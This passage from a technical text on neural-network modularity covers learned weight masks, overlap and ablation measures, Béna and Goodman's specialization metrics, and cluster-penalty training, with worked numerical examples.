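All the tests described so far start with a group of units and measure what it does. Researchers can also start with a subtask and search the trained network for the weights it needs. Csordás and colleagues, whose addition and multiplication task appeared earlier, did this with a learned mask, which is a trained on/off choice for every weight. They masked weights because they see units as little more than wires, and two functions can pass through the same unit while using different weights.

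### Training the mask

The network first learns the full task in the usual way, and from then on its weights stay fixed. Each weight wᵢ gets a trainable score lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

P(keep) = σ(lᵢ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−lᵢ))

All the probabilities start at 0.9. At each training step, the procedure draws a random mask in which bᵢ is 1 for a weight it keeps and 0 for a weight it drops. It runs the network with the weights wᵢ × bᵢ, using only examples of the chosen subtask, and adjusts the scores to minimize

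subtask loss + α × Σ lᵢ

The second term pushes every score down with the same strength, α. A weight stays in the mask only if the subtask loss pushes its score back up, which happens when the network does better with the weight than without it. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5. Most probabilities end up close to 0 or 1, so this cutoff changes little.

Csordás and colleagues used a mask that could only keep or delete each weight. A mask with intermediate values, such as 0.7, would be easier to train, but it could rescale the weights and make the network compute something new.

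An on/off choice is hard to train because a tiny change in a score almost never flips bᵢ, so the loss usually has no slope to follow. To get around this, they first compute a smooth value between 0 and 1:

sᵢ = σ(lᵢ − ln(ln U₁ ÷ ln U₂))

U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. If sᵢ is above 0.5, bᵢ is 1; otherwise it is 0. The random term is distributed so that bᵢ equals 1 with probability σ(lᵢ).

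The network runs with bᵢ, but the gradient calculation treats bᵢ as if it were sᵢ, whose slope is sᵢ(1 − sᵢ). This shortcut is the straight-through estimator. If L is the subtask loss and w′ᵢ = wᵢbᵢ is the masked weight, the gradient for lᵢ is

∂L/∂w′ᵢ × wᵢ × sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + α

Suppose wᵢ is 2, sᵢ is 0.5 and ∂L/∂w′ᵢ is −0.3, so a larger weight would lower the loss. The first part of the gradient is −0.3 × 2 × 0.25 = −0.15. With α = 0.1 the total is −0.05, so training raises the score, but with α = 0.2 the total is +0.05, so training lowers it even though the weight is useful.

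If α is too small, every mask keeps unnecessary weights, so subtasks appear to share more weights than they do. If α is too large, masks lose weights that the subtask needs. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the full task, which should keep nearly all the useful weights. They raised α until accuracy began to fall, then lowered it until the masked network kept most of its original accuracy, for example 95 percent.

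### Three measures on a small example

Suppose a network has 20 weights, ten in cluster A and ten in cluster B, and researchers train one mask on addition and another on multiplication. The table shows how many weights each mask keeps.

| | In cluster A | In cluster B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Addition mask** | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| **Multiplication mask** | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| **In both masks** | 2 | 2 | 4 |

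The first measure is the overlap between the masks. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one of them, which gives 4/16 = 0.25. Intersection over minimum divides the same count by the size of the smaller mask, which gives 4/8 = 0.5. It equals 1 whenever one mask lies entirely inside the other.

An IoU of 0.25 makes these two masks only slightly more separate than chance. Two random masks of 8 and 12 weights, drawn from the same 20, would share 8 × 12 ÷ 20 = 4.8 weights on average, for an IoU of about 0.32. This chance level rises with the size of the masks, so an overlap means little unless the sizes are known.

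The second measure is mask share, which Béna and Goodman define as the fraction of a mask's weights that lie inside a cluster. Cluster A's share of the addition mask is 6/8 = 0.75, and cluster B's share of the multiplication mask is 10/12 = 0.83. The share expected by chance is 0.5 for both, because each cluster contains half of the weights. By this measure the clusters look fairly specialized, although the overlap between the masks is close to chance.

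The third measure is the damage from deleting the masked weights. The network might have these accuracies, in percent:

| | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| **Intact network** | 100 | 100 |
| **Only the addition mask** | 99 | 1 |
| **Without the addition mask** | 2 | 35 |

The second row, an ON-intervention on weights, suggests perfect specialization. In the third row, an OFF-intervention, deleting the addition weights also lowers the multiplication score by 65 points, because four of those eight weights belong to both masks. Csordás and colleagues note that this kind of deletion is informative only when the masks don't overlap. Deleting only the four weights unique to the addition mask would be a cleaner test.

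### Different functions and repeated functions

Csordás and colleagues tested whether a network uses different weights for different functions and the same weights whenever it repeats a function. A network built from reusable modules should do both.

For the first test, they used the addition and multiplication task, where both operations share input and output units. For the second, networks received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. Common inputs encourage sharing and separate inputs discourage it, so each design works against the property it tests for.

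They trained feedforward networks and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a built-in memory. A feedforward network can't use the same weights for two sums at once, so it received one pair of numbers at a time. In every case, the network with only one operation's mask scored 100 percent on that operation and at most 3 percent on the other. The results were much less uniform when they deleted the masked weights and kept the rest:

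| Network and task | Deleted weights | Accuracy on that operation | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feedforward, add or multiply** | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| **LSTM, add or multiply** | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| **Feedforward, two sums** | First sum | 20% | 94% |
| | Second sum | 21% | 92% |
| **LSTM, two sums** | First sum | 2% | 100% |
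| | Second sum | 2% | 99% |

The networks used almost entirely separate weights for two copies of the same operation, but shared weights between addition and multiplication. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They count the networks as passing the first test and failing the second.

The pass is weak because it relies on the ON-interventions and on low overlap in the hidden layers, and the paper acknowledges that the deletions show only limited separation. Multiplication also needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition in the feedforward network, so the IoU could not have exceeded 1/3.8, or about 0.26, even if multiplication had used every addition weight.

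The evidence that the network fails to share weights is more convincing. To check that the method could detect sharing, the researchers copied the first pair's input and output weights to the second pair, so that the two pairs were indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers.

Networks also reused few weights when they learned a series of tasks. Each task scrambled the pixels of MNIST digits in a different way, so a new first layer that undid the scrambling would have let the network reuse everything after it. The tasks shared less than 20 percent of the weights while the network still had free capacity.

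Csordás and colleagues suggest that reusing a module is hard because a network must bring different data to it, and ordinary weights must move and transform the data at the same time. However, the hidden layers apparently contained several subnetworks that could add, and the mask had found just one of them. When the researchers deleted the masked weights only from the hidden layers and left the input and output layers complete, networks still scored around 90 percent on both sums.

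For this reason, researchers should also compare masks for two subtasks with masks trained separately for the same subtask. In small image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for each of 100 subtasks and found that each pair had an IoU of 93 percent on average. They did not report this figure for the arithmetic networks, where the redundancy appeared.

### New combinations of familiar commands

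In the SCAN dataset, the task is to translate commands into a series of moves, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. Networks trained on "jump" only by itself usually fail on "jump twice", even after learning to do other actions twice. They may never have learned a general rule for "twice", or they may have learned one without connecting it to "jump".

To separate these explanations, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands, so both networks could already handle "jump twice". They then trained masks on a restricted set in which "jump" appeared only alone but other actions appeared in combinations. If the networks had used one rule for every action, the masks should have kept that rule, because the other actions still needed it.

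Accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half of the weights that produce the jump move. The networks therefore used some weights only for particular combinations, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as recognizing patterns rather than following general rules. They found a similar drop on school mathematics problems when they trained masks on easy examples and tested them on hard ones.

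This interpretation is plausible, but the deleted weights may also have made a general rule more reliable. A single "jump" is an easy command, so the mask could remove weights that the network needs only when the right answer is less clear. The masked networks still performed better on new combinations than networks trained only on the restricted commands.

### Removing one class from CIFAR-10

For image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues trained one mask on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten more masks, each with a different class left out. They always used the full task's mask for the output layer, so any damage had to come from the layers that detect features.

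Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percent in a small convolutional network and by almost 100 percent for some classes in ResNet-110, a much deeper network. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. Without the weights used for airplanes, the small network often labeled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. With dropout, accuracy on the missing class fell further.

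These results can be consistent with Hod and colleagues' finding that clusters were mostly no more class-specific than random groups, because the weights that serve one class don't have to lie in one cluster. Neither study measured how much of each class's exclusive set falls inside each cluster, which would test this directly.

Training the mask on examples without airplanes may also exaggerate the effect, because "airplane" is then always a wrong answer and suppressing it can lower the loss. The mask may therefore delete weights that favor "airplane" even if they help slightly with other classes. The experiment shows that a network can lose one class with little damage to the rest, but not that the deleted weights had no other use.

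### Whether a mask creates the function it finds

The main objection to learned masks is that finding a subnetwork is itself a kind of training. A network with only 20 weights has more than a million possible masks. Suppose a unit computes a − b. A mask that deletes the weight on b makes the unit copy a, although nothing in the intact network did so. Hattie Zhou and colleagues showed in 2019 that masks can even get useful performance from random, untrained weights.

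Csordás and colleagues replied with a test in which they masked roughly half of a network's layers and left the others complete. If the mask had created a new computation, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones, but accuracy fell only slightly in nearly all cases. The exception was a large feedforward network on the two-sum task with its early layers masked, and a smaller version of that network did not have this problem. They also argue that a mask is less likely to create a new function when the trained network already performs that function well.

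Another reply is to limit how many weights a mask may keep. Béna and Goodman allowed only 5 percent, so a mask couldn't pass the test by keeping almost everything. The limit alone doesn't answer the objection, because there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 weights out of 1,000. They therefore also trained masks on untrained networks, and the resulting subnetworks performed substantially worse. This shows that training improved the subnetworks, but not that the intact network used them separately.

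### Keeping the subnetwork, then removing it

Removing the subnetwork tests whether the intact network relies on it. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) made this test central to *Break It Down*. Their networks saw four images and had to pick the one that broke a rule, such as "one shape is inside the other and touching it". This rule has two parts, "inside" and "contact", and they call detecting each one a subroutine. A network might detect each part separately or learn only what the combination looks like.

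They trained a mask for each subroutine with a different method, continuous sparsification, which uses no random choices. Its objective is

subroutine loss + λ × Σ σ(β × sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is a trainable score for weight i. The multiplier β grows during training until the soft mask is almost binary. A score of 0.02 gives a mask value of 0.505 when β is 1 and 0.982 when β is 200. Because the mask changes smoothly during training, this method needs no straight-through estimator. The second term approaches a count of the weights kept.

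The researchers then tested each subnetwork on two sets of images, one that required its own subroutine and one that required the other. If the network has separate subroutines, keeping only the "inside" subnetwork should give better results on "inside" than on "contact", and removing it should give better results on "contact" than on "inside".

Lepori and colleagues ran both tests on two sizes of ResNet, a common image network, and on BERT-Small, a language model that had to judge grammatical agreement. Keeping only the subnetwork gave significantly different accuracy on the two subroutines in all 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine, but removing it did so in only 8. In ResNet50, for example, when the two subroutines were contact and counting shapes, contact seemed to depend on a separate subnetwork, while counting was more spread out.

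A control with untrained networks shows why the removal test is necessary. Masks learned on random weights also produced subnetworks that could perform one subroutine but not the other. In ResNet50, the keep-only results of trained and untrained networks did not differ significantly in any of six cases, while the removal results differed significantly in three. In BERT-Small, the keep-only results differed in three of four cases and the removal results in all four.

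When a subnetwork was removed from untrained BERT-Small networks, they often did worse on the other subroutine than on the one whose subnetwork was missing, the opposite of the expected pattern. A trained network could therefore differ from an untrained one in this test without being modular. For example, removing the subnetwork for the subroutine that checks the verb from the trained network produced no significant difference between the two subroutines, but the contrast with the untrained network was highly significant.

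Lepori and colleagues also tried 24 mask-training settings for each trained network and subroutine, and chose the one whose results looked most modular on validation data when they removed the subnetwork. They reused these settings for the untrained networks without a separate search. This favors the trained networks, so the experiment is better evidence that separable subnetworks exist than of how common they are.

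In one ResNet50, they learned each mask three times. The three masks for "inside" had an IoU of at least 0.96 in every layer, while those for counting shapes ranged from 0.13 to 0.52. In every layer, the two subroutines overlapped less than the counting masks did with each other, with an IoU of 0.03 to 0.32. That comparison used only the weights common to all three masks for each subroutine, which made the counting set smaller and probably lowered its overlap with the other. The differences among the counting masks suggest that several masks would have been adequate.

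### Masks in language models and sparse networks

Later studies often mask activations instead of weights. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), Mondorf, Wold and Plank trained one transformer on ten string-editing operations, then learned a mask for each operation. They first checked the method on small transformers built from hand-written rules, where they knew which neurons mattered, and the masks recovered all of those neurons. Trained networks are harder because they can contain spare copies of important neurons.

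Most pairs of masks in the trained transformer had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. The largest mask kept 39 percent of the activations, and two random masks of that size would have an IoU of about 0.24, so many of these overlaps are unremarkable. The masks for reversing, swapping and shifting a string had higher IoUs, from 0.36 to 0.42. This could reflect reuse, or all three operations could depend on the same few layers.

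Mondorf and colleagues also combined masks. Neither the mask for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could perform "echo", which repeats only the last symbol, but the two together reached 78 percent. The full network could already perform "echo", and a larger mask restores more of that network, so this result doesn't establish that the modules combined to do something new. Random masks of the same size as the combined mask would show how much of the gain came from size. The masks also changed noticeably when the researchers replaced missing activations with zeros instead of averages. The same choice can change the results of ablating a cluster.

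Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give a stronger answer to the objection about created functions in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving only about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They then learned masks over neurons and other small components for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. At the same task loss, the resulting subnetworks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Keeping only the subnetwork preserved performance, and removing it severely harmed performance. The size of what remains after pruning can itself serve as a measure, as in the effective circuit size that Golechha and colleagues use.

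One of these subnetworks determined whether the model closed a list with one bracket or two. It averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues expected a long list to dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The model made those mistakes even without the mask. A function created by the mask would not have predicted an error in the intact model. This kind of evidence takes much more work than measuring overlap. Interpreting each subnetwork took about a day of a researcher's time.

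Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, selected weights without training a mask. They studied networks that performed five operations on binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). For each operation, they deleted one weight at a time, measured how much the output changed, and kept roughly the quarter of the weights in each layer that changed it most. This procedure never searches for a combination of weights that performs well, so it has much less opportunity to create a new function. Like any test that deletes one part at a time, however, it can miss redundant weights.

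An L1 penalty made the subnetworks smaller and more selective. One score measured how strongly each weight's importance concentrated on particular operations. In the deepest hidden layer, it was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with it. The difference in performance was more modest: in two versions of the experiment that gave one operation extra weight in training, subnetworks scored 0.16 to 0.19 higher on their own operation than on the others, relative to the full network. Accuracy counts individual bits, and guessing gets about half of them right, which narrows the gap. Shi and colleagues did not report results for removing a subnetwork and keeping the rest.

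To test whether the subnetworks could work together, they fed the output of the addition subnetwork, along with a, into the multiplication subnetwork to compute a(a + b) without retraining. With a strong enough penalty, this matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on that operation. The learned parts were therefore reusable, but the researchers themselves had converted the intermediate answer back into the input format and passed it to the next part. Csordás and colleagues think passing the answer on is hard for ordinary networks to learn.

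## Checking the measures where the subtasks are known

When two measures disagree about a trained network, researchers usually can't tell which one is wrong, because nobody knows what the clusters do. It helps to test the measures on networks where the right answer is partly known in advance. Béna and Goodman built such networks for this purpose and ran several measures on the same ones. They changed the set of measures between the 2021 version of their study and the version published in *Nature Communications* in January 2025.

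### A task that needs one shared bit

The network has two recurrent modules, which update their activity over a few time steps. Module A receives an image of one handwritten digit and module B receives an image of another. The correct answer is the first digit if both are even or both are odd, and the second digit otherwise. For example, the answer for 4 and 8 is 4, and the answer for 0 and 3 is 3.

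The network must recognize both digits, but each module needs to recognize only its own. Each module can then send the other its digit's parity, a single bit, which gives both enough information to determine which digit is the answer. The task therefore has two known subtasks, naming the first digit and naming the second, and requires very little communication.

As in the earlier two-digit example, the class-wise range would not detect this division of labor, because every label depends equally on both modules. Béna and Goodman instead measured how strongly each module was associated with each of the two input digits.

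The correct reading is known only when the digits are independent and no connections link the modules, because module A then can't carry any information about the second digit. With some connections, the network could still divide the work perfectly, but training won't necessarily find that solution. A low reading could then mean either that the measure is poor or that the modules aren't specialized.

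### Turning connections into a value of Q

Each module has n units with all n² possible connections among them. A fraction p of the n² possible connections runs from A to B, and the same fraction runs from B to A. The network then has 2n² connections inside modules and 2pn² between them, so the share inside modules is 1/(1 + p). Chance would give a share of 1/2 for two equal modules, and Q is the difference:

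Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) ÷ (2(1 + p))

For p = 0.1, this is 0.9/2.2, or about 0.41. The table also shows how many connections run in each direction. The 2021 networks had modules of 100 units, and the main 2025 experiment used modules of 25.

| p | Q | Connections each way, 25 units | Connections each way, 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 625 | 10,000 |
| **0.1** | 0.409 | about 62 | 1,000 |
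| **0.01** | 0.490 | about 6 | 100 |
| **0.0016** | 0.498 | 1 | 16 |

Q barely changes in the range where communication becomes scarce. With modules of 100 units, cutting the connections between them from 100 to 1 in each direction raises Q by only 0.01. This is why Béna and Goodman found a clearer relationship when they plotted specialization against p on a logarithmic scale.

Clusterability has the same problem. If all the connections were equally strong, C would equal 1/(1 + p). A network with a Q of 0.45 would then have a C of 0.95, even though more than 500 connections would run in each direction between modules of 100 units.

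### The 2021 measures

Each measure produces a number M(m, k) for the tie between module m and digit k. In 2021, Béna and Goodman used three.

For the readout measure, M is the accuracy of a module's readout, its final connections to the ten digit labels, after it has been retrained to name digit k. The network was first trained on the parity task and then frozen, so only the readout changed during retraining.

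An unrestricted readout would succeed even on an untrained module. With 100 units and ten labels, it has 1,000 weights to adjust, so it can learn to do most of the recognition itself.

The readout has only 50 weights when it is trained on the five-unit bottleneck, so more of the processing needed to identify the digit must happen in the module. But low accuracy then becomes ambiguous, because the module may represent the digit in its 100 units without passing it on to those five.

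For the mask measure, a mask keeps the 5 percent of weights most useful for naming digit k, and M is the module's share of those weights. The correlation measure compares a module's activity on pairs of examples that share digit k but differ in the other digit. If module A responds only to the first digit, its activity should be similar on two examples with the same first digit.

They then turned each pair of values into a normalized difference:

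score of m = (M(m, 1) − M(m, 2)) ÷ (M(m, 1) + M(m, 2))

The score is 1 if the module is tied only to the first digit, −1 if only to the second, and 0 if equally to both. A module that holds 75 percent of the mask for the first digit and 25 percent of the mask for the second scores 0.5.

This formula doesn't suit accuracy very well because guessing gets 10 percent of digits right. If the readout from a module names the first digit perfectly and the second at chance, the module scores (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1) = 0.82, even though it is as specialized as possible. The formula also ignores overall accuracy, so accuracies of 20 and 10 percent give the same score as 90 and 45 percent.

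### The 2025 measures

The later version fixes both problems by subtracting a baseline b, the value a measure takes when a module has no tie to a digit:

M̄(m, k) = (M(m, k) − b) ÷ (1 − b)

score of m = M̄(m, 1) − M̄(m, 2)

For accuracy on handwritten digits, b is 0.1. The table compares the two formulas on invented accuracies.

| Accuracy on first digit | Accuracy on second digit | 2021 score | 2025 score |
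|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 45% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

The score for the whole network is half the absolute difference between the two modules' scores. It reaches 1 only if the modules specialize fully on opposite digits. But a score of 0.5 can arise in different ways. Module A may be fully specialized while B does equally well on both digits (scores of 1 and 0), or each module may be half specialized (0.5 and −0.5), so the separate scores are worth reporting too.

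Béna and Goodman kept the correlation measure, using the average correlation over all pairs of examples as its baseline. They replaced the other two measures with probing and ablation. Each probe was a small classifier trained to identify one digit from the activity of one frozen module. For the ablation measure, they trained a single readout to identify the digits from both modules together, then silenced one module and recorded how much worse the readout did on each digit. The ablations described earlier instead measure damage to performance on the network's original task.

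Probing and ablation can disagree because probing measures what information a module holds, while ablation measures what the shared readout uses. Suppose a probe on module A decodes the first digit perfectly and the second digit with 60 percent accuracy. The shared readout may not use A's weak copy of the second digit, because B holds a better one. Silencing A then doesn't reduce accuracy on the second digit, so A looks fully specialized by ablation. A's probing score is only 1 − (0.6 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.44.

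An untrained network would be a useful control for the probing measure. With only one connection between the modules, even random weights would leave module A with plenty of information about its own digit and almost none about the other. A high score when Q is near its maximum therefore shows that the information stayed separate, but the wiring alone could have produced much of that separation.

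### One network, two verdicts

In the 2021 version, all three measures rose with Q. The mask measure was already rising substantially from a Q of about 0.4, while the readout and correlation measures stayed low until about 0.49. This small difference in Q corresponds to a more than tenfold drop in connections, from roughly 1,100 in each direction at 0.4 to 100 at 0.49.

The measures lead to different conclusions about the networks with a Q of 0.45, which have about 530 connections in each direction. From these networks alone, a researcher using only the mask measure would conclude that structural modularity had begun to produce specialized modules, while one using only the readout or the correlations would conclude that it had produced almost no specialization.

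The two conclusions may describe different properties of the same networks. The image of the first digit enters through module A, so the shortest route to the answer runs through A, and a mask that can keep only 5 percent of the weights is likely to keep those on that route. Hundreds of connections can also carry information about the first digit to module B, where a readout can decode it. In the terms that Béna and Goodman borrow from Fodor, module A could carry out most of a subfunction even though its information isn't confined to that module.

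The 2025 measures agreed better with each other. Probing, ablation and correlation all showed only weak specialization at Q values above 0.4 and rose sharply as Q neared its maximum. Béna and Goodman take this agreement as a sign that the measures capture something real in common, even though specialization has no agreed definition.

That is reasonable, but the measures agree mostly on the trend. Almost any sensible measure of separation should rise as the connections between two modules disappear. The mask measure, which had differed most from the others, was also no longer in the set. A Q of 0.45 also meant something different in the smaller modules, where only about 33 connections ran in each direction.

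The results are further complicated by the sparsest networks' accuracy, which was only about 60 percent. A network could do equally well by ignoring parity and always naming the second digit, which is correct whenever the parities differ (50 percent of pairs) and whenever the digits are equal (another 10 percent). Measured specialization was therefore strongest where the modules were barely cooperating. A high score in these networks shows that the modules read separate digits, but it doesn't show that they successfully divided the whole task.

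### Correlated digits, small modules and shared inputs

Béna and Goodman next varied the data and the architecture, mostly using the probing measure. Specialization fell when they made the two digits equal more often, and the modules did not specialize when the digits were highly correlated. This makes sense because a module with information about one digit then also has a lot of information about the other.

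Correlated subtasks make specialization less useful to the network, but they also make it harder to measure, so part of such a fall could come from the measure. If the digits are equal half the time, a probe on a module that reads only the first digit can guess that the second is the same and be right 50 percent of the time. The module would then score only 0.56 despite specializing perfectly, unless the researchers trained and tested the probe on independent digits.

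Specialization was stronger when each module's inputs were letters from a different part of the alphabet. Learning to recognize one set of letters then helps less with the other, and a module that handled both sets would need more capacity.

Scarce resources also encouraged specialization. When each module had its own input, specialization depended mainly on the number of connections between modules, because a module could only get information about the other digit through them. When both modules saw both digits, specialization was weaker and depended mainly on module size. It appeared when a module was too small to recognize both digits by itself.

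The networks with shared inputs provide better evidence that training can create specialization. Their wiring doesn't tie a module to a particular digit, so a network that hadn't learned anything should have no consistent preference. With separate inputs, the wiring already largely determines which digit each module handles.

The output design also affected the scores. In some networks each module had its own readout, and the module with the strongest single output decided the answer. Training often produced one module that made nearly all the decisions and another that only supplied context. The deciding module had to know both digits, so it scored low on measures of specialization by digit. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that dividing the work by role in this way is arguably a form of specialization that their measures don't detect.

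### Specialization that changes from step to step

A recurrent network's activity changes at every time step, so a module's specialization score can change while the network processes a single pair of images. Béna and Goodman measured this in networks with two modules, each of which received its own digit and fed a common readout. When many connections linked the modules, specialization dropped as soon as they began to communicate. It didn't fall further, probably because the images stayed the same and the modules had little information left to exchange.

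When the images were noisy and changed at every step, specialization in highly connected networks kept falling, especially at high noise. Each step brought new information about the digits, so it remained useful for the modules to communicate.

In another test, the inputs began as pure noise, and each digit appeared at a random time. Neither module was specialized before a digit appeared. If module A's digit appeared first, both modules began to specialize on it. Once both digits were present, each module specialized on its own digit, and then specialization declined.

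The network score measures only the difference between the two modules, so it is close to zero when both specialize on the first digit and also when neither holds any information. A researcher who recorded only the network score at the last step would miss the early specialization and why it disappeared.

### From two modules to larger networks

The experiment shows that a network can have well-separated modules without much specialization, and one clear case is enough to show this. The threshold probably doesn't carry over to other setups, because it depends on the size of the modules, the task and the measure. Even the maximum of Q changes with the number of modules.

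Béna and Goodman point out that if a fixed notion of specialization already has trouble in such a simple system, it is unlikely to be adequate for a complex one. But they also note that the system's simplicity may have kept specialization from appearing. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) gives some support to the second view. On its benchmarks, which have known rules, specialized modules improved performance much more when a task contained many rules than when it contained few. Specialization may likewise offer too little benefit in a task with only two digits to read.

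They also tested only the two modules they had defined. The tanh networks described earlier show that functions can be separate without following the boundaries between groups of units. Even when Saha and colleagues searched for the best way to assign those networks' units to two tasks, the dissociation score was only 0.08.

Conversely, training for functional separation doesn't reliably produce structural separation. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization*, training discouraged two groups of units from sharing information. Over 20 runs on a working-memory task, the modularity of the connections averaged only 0.114, and about half the runs developed no clear modular structure.

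*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general, mathematical account of when modules specialize. It analyzes deep linear networks, which have several layers but no function such as ReLU between them. These networks can only compute weighted sums of their inputs, but they are simple enough that researchers can calculate exactly how training changes them.

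In one example, eight objects differ in size, shape and color, with two options for each. The network receives these three features along with a separate input that identifies each object. Some of its outputs depend only on the features. The network can learn these outputs from the features or memorize the right output for each object. Three randomly chosen objects provide enough information to learn the rule from the features 57 percent of the time, and four do so 91 percent of the time, while memorizing requires all eight.

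Jarvis and colleagues count a module as specialized if it learns the rule without any influence from the identities. They proved that an ordinary, fully connected network never specializes in this sense on their family of datasets. Giving the rule-based outputs their own module helps, but that module specializes only if its inputs also exclude the identities.

They then tried a nonlinear convolutional network on images of three handwritten digits in a row. Thirty outputs identified the digits separately, and another 1,000 identified the whole number, from 0 to 999. In an ordinary network, learning the whole number interfered with learning the separate digits. A network with two separate halves, one for each kind of output, learned to identify the digits with almost no error on either training or test images. Both halves received the whole image, so dividing the outputs was enough here without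 dividing the inputs, possibly because an image contains no ready-made identity input to exclude.

The theory fits Béna and Goodman's finding that correlated digits prevent specialization. It also gives a reason to expect the same problem in natural images. A module meant to recognize red might not specialize if many of the red objects in its inputs were Ferraris, because the Ferrari logo would be an equally good clue.

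But the theory sets a strict standard, which a module could fail while scoring 0.95 on the normalized difference. The proofs show that identities have some influence on the module, but that influence could be small. Complete specialization in these linear networks therefore requires perfect allocation, while partial specialization may require much less.

The weights a network starts with can also decide the outcome. In Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, specialization means that one unit accounts for a feature while the others stay inactive. They analyzed a linear network with two hidden units that could each learn the same relationship. A unit's imbalance is

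λ = (outgoing weight)² − sum of (incoming weights)²

and this value stays constant during training. If s is the strength of the relationship, the speed of learning depends on √(4s² + λ²). With s = 1, a balanced unit has a value of 2, and a unit with an imbalance of 3 has a value of 3.6. If one unit is fast enough, it finishes learning before the other begins and leaves it nothing to learn.

The effect also appeared in nonlinear networks. Earlier work had found that networks with sigmoid-like units specialize and ReLU networks don't, but Jarvis and colleagues reversed the result by choosing different starting weights. They also trained networks to reconstruct images and found that larger starting weights produced less separation between features, while the quality of the reconstructions stayed about the same. Two networks can therefore perform about equally well on the same task but differ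 in specialization, so a result from a test network may hold only for that network's initialization.

Other studies have used known subtasks without building modules in advance. Shi and colleagues, who identified subnetworks by deleting one weight at a time, also trained networks on pairs of digit images. On the original binary tasks, they checked the deletion method against a second one, which uses the slope of the output to estimate the effect of deleting a weight. Both methods found subnetworks that did better on their own operation than on others. Since both estimate the effect of removing one weight, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a probe and an ablation would be.

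Their results also show how much measured specialization can depend on the layer and the stage of training. Under a sparsity penalty, the deepest hidden layer scored only 0.516 after 1,000 of the 5,000 rounds of training but later reached 0.883, while the first layer remained only weakly specialized. Béna and Goodman's networks could not have revealed a difference between layers because they had only one recurrent layer per module.

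In large language models, researchers can label the tasks but don't know the right division of labor, so they can check only whether different methods agree. Han and colleagues repeated their ablations on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, replacing neurons' activity with zeros, averages or values from an alternative version of the problem. In every domain, removing neurons important to that domain did more damage than removing neurons from other domains, whichever replacement they used. The result is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one kind of replacement, but a flaw in how the researchers selected the neurons could affect all three methods.

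## The clusterability loss and its changing verdict

Penalizing connections between clusters during training might make the clusters specialize. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, September 2024) introduced such a penalty and concluded that it produced clusters specialized on particular labels. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, February 2025) repeated the claim and extended the work to language models. The July 2025 revision of that second paper, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, withdrew the claim.

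### How the penalty changes the weights

In the 2025 versions, training minimizes

cross-entropy loss − λ × C

Here C is the clusterability of a layer, the share of its squared weight that lies inside clusters, and λ sets how much clusterability counts relative to accuracy. When the penalty covers several layers, it uses the sum of their C values. The February version gives λ as 40 in the main text and 20 in an appendix, and reports stable results across various values of λ.

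The derivative of C shows what the penalty does to a single weight w. If S is the sum of all the squared weights in the layer, then

∂C/∂w = 2w(1 − C) ÷ S, for a weight inside a cluster

∂C/∂w = −2wC ÷ S, for a weight between clusters

The penalty therefore pushes weights inside clusters away from zero and pulls weights between clusters toward it. In an ordinary layer with four clusters, C is about 0.25, so the push is three times as strong as the pull on a weight of the same size. When C reaches 0.95, the pull is 19 times as strong as the push. The pull also weakens as a weight shrinks, so most connections between clusters become very small without reaching zero.

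The image classifiers were small. The CIFAR-10 classifier had a convolutional layer with 16 channels, followed by fully connected layers of 64 units, so dividing a fully connected layer into four clusters gives 16 units per cluster. For the workshop paper, Golechha and colleagues trained the network on all the images once, used a spectral method to find clusters from its weights, and then trained it for ten more rounds with the penalty. In 2025 they usually applied the penalty to fixed blocks of units from the start of training.

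### From raw to squared weights

The workshop paper used a different formula for the penalty, with raw weights instead of squared ones:

E = (sum of Wᵢⱼ over pairs in the same cluster) ÷ (sum of Wᵢⱼ over all pairs)

In this formula, positive and negative weights can cancel. The four-by-four matrix used earlier to illustrate clusterability has a C of 0.9. Its weights inside clusters add up to 10 and all its weights add up to 12, so E is 0.83, which is close to C. If the connection from A1 to B4 grows from 1 to 10 and the one from A2 to B3 changes from −1 to −10, the two strongest connections in the layer run between clusters, and C falls to 0.15. E is still 0.83, because 10 and −10 cancel just as 1 and −1 did.

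E can exceed 1, so it isn't a true share. If the other two connections between clusters in the original matrix change from 1 to −1, the total falls to 8 and E rises to 10/8 = 1.25. A network can therefore raise E by making connections between clusters strongly negative, which makes the clusters depend on each other more. Squaring the weights fixes both problems.

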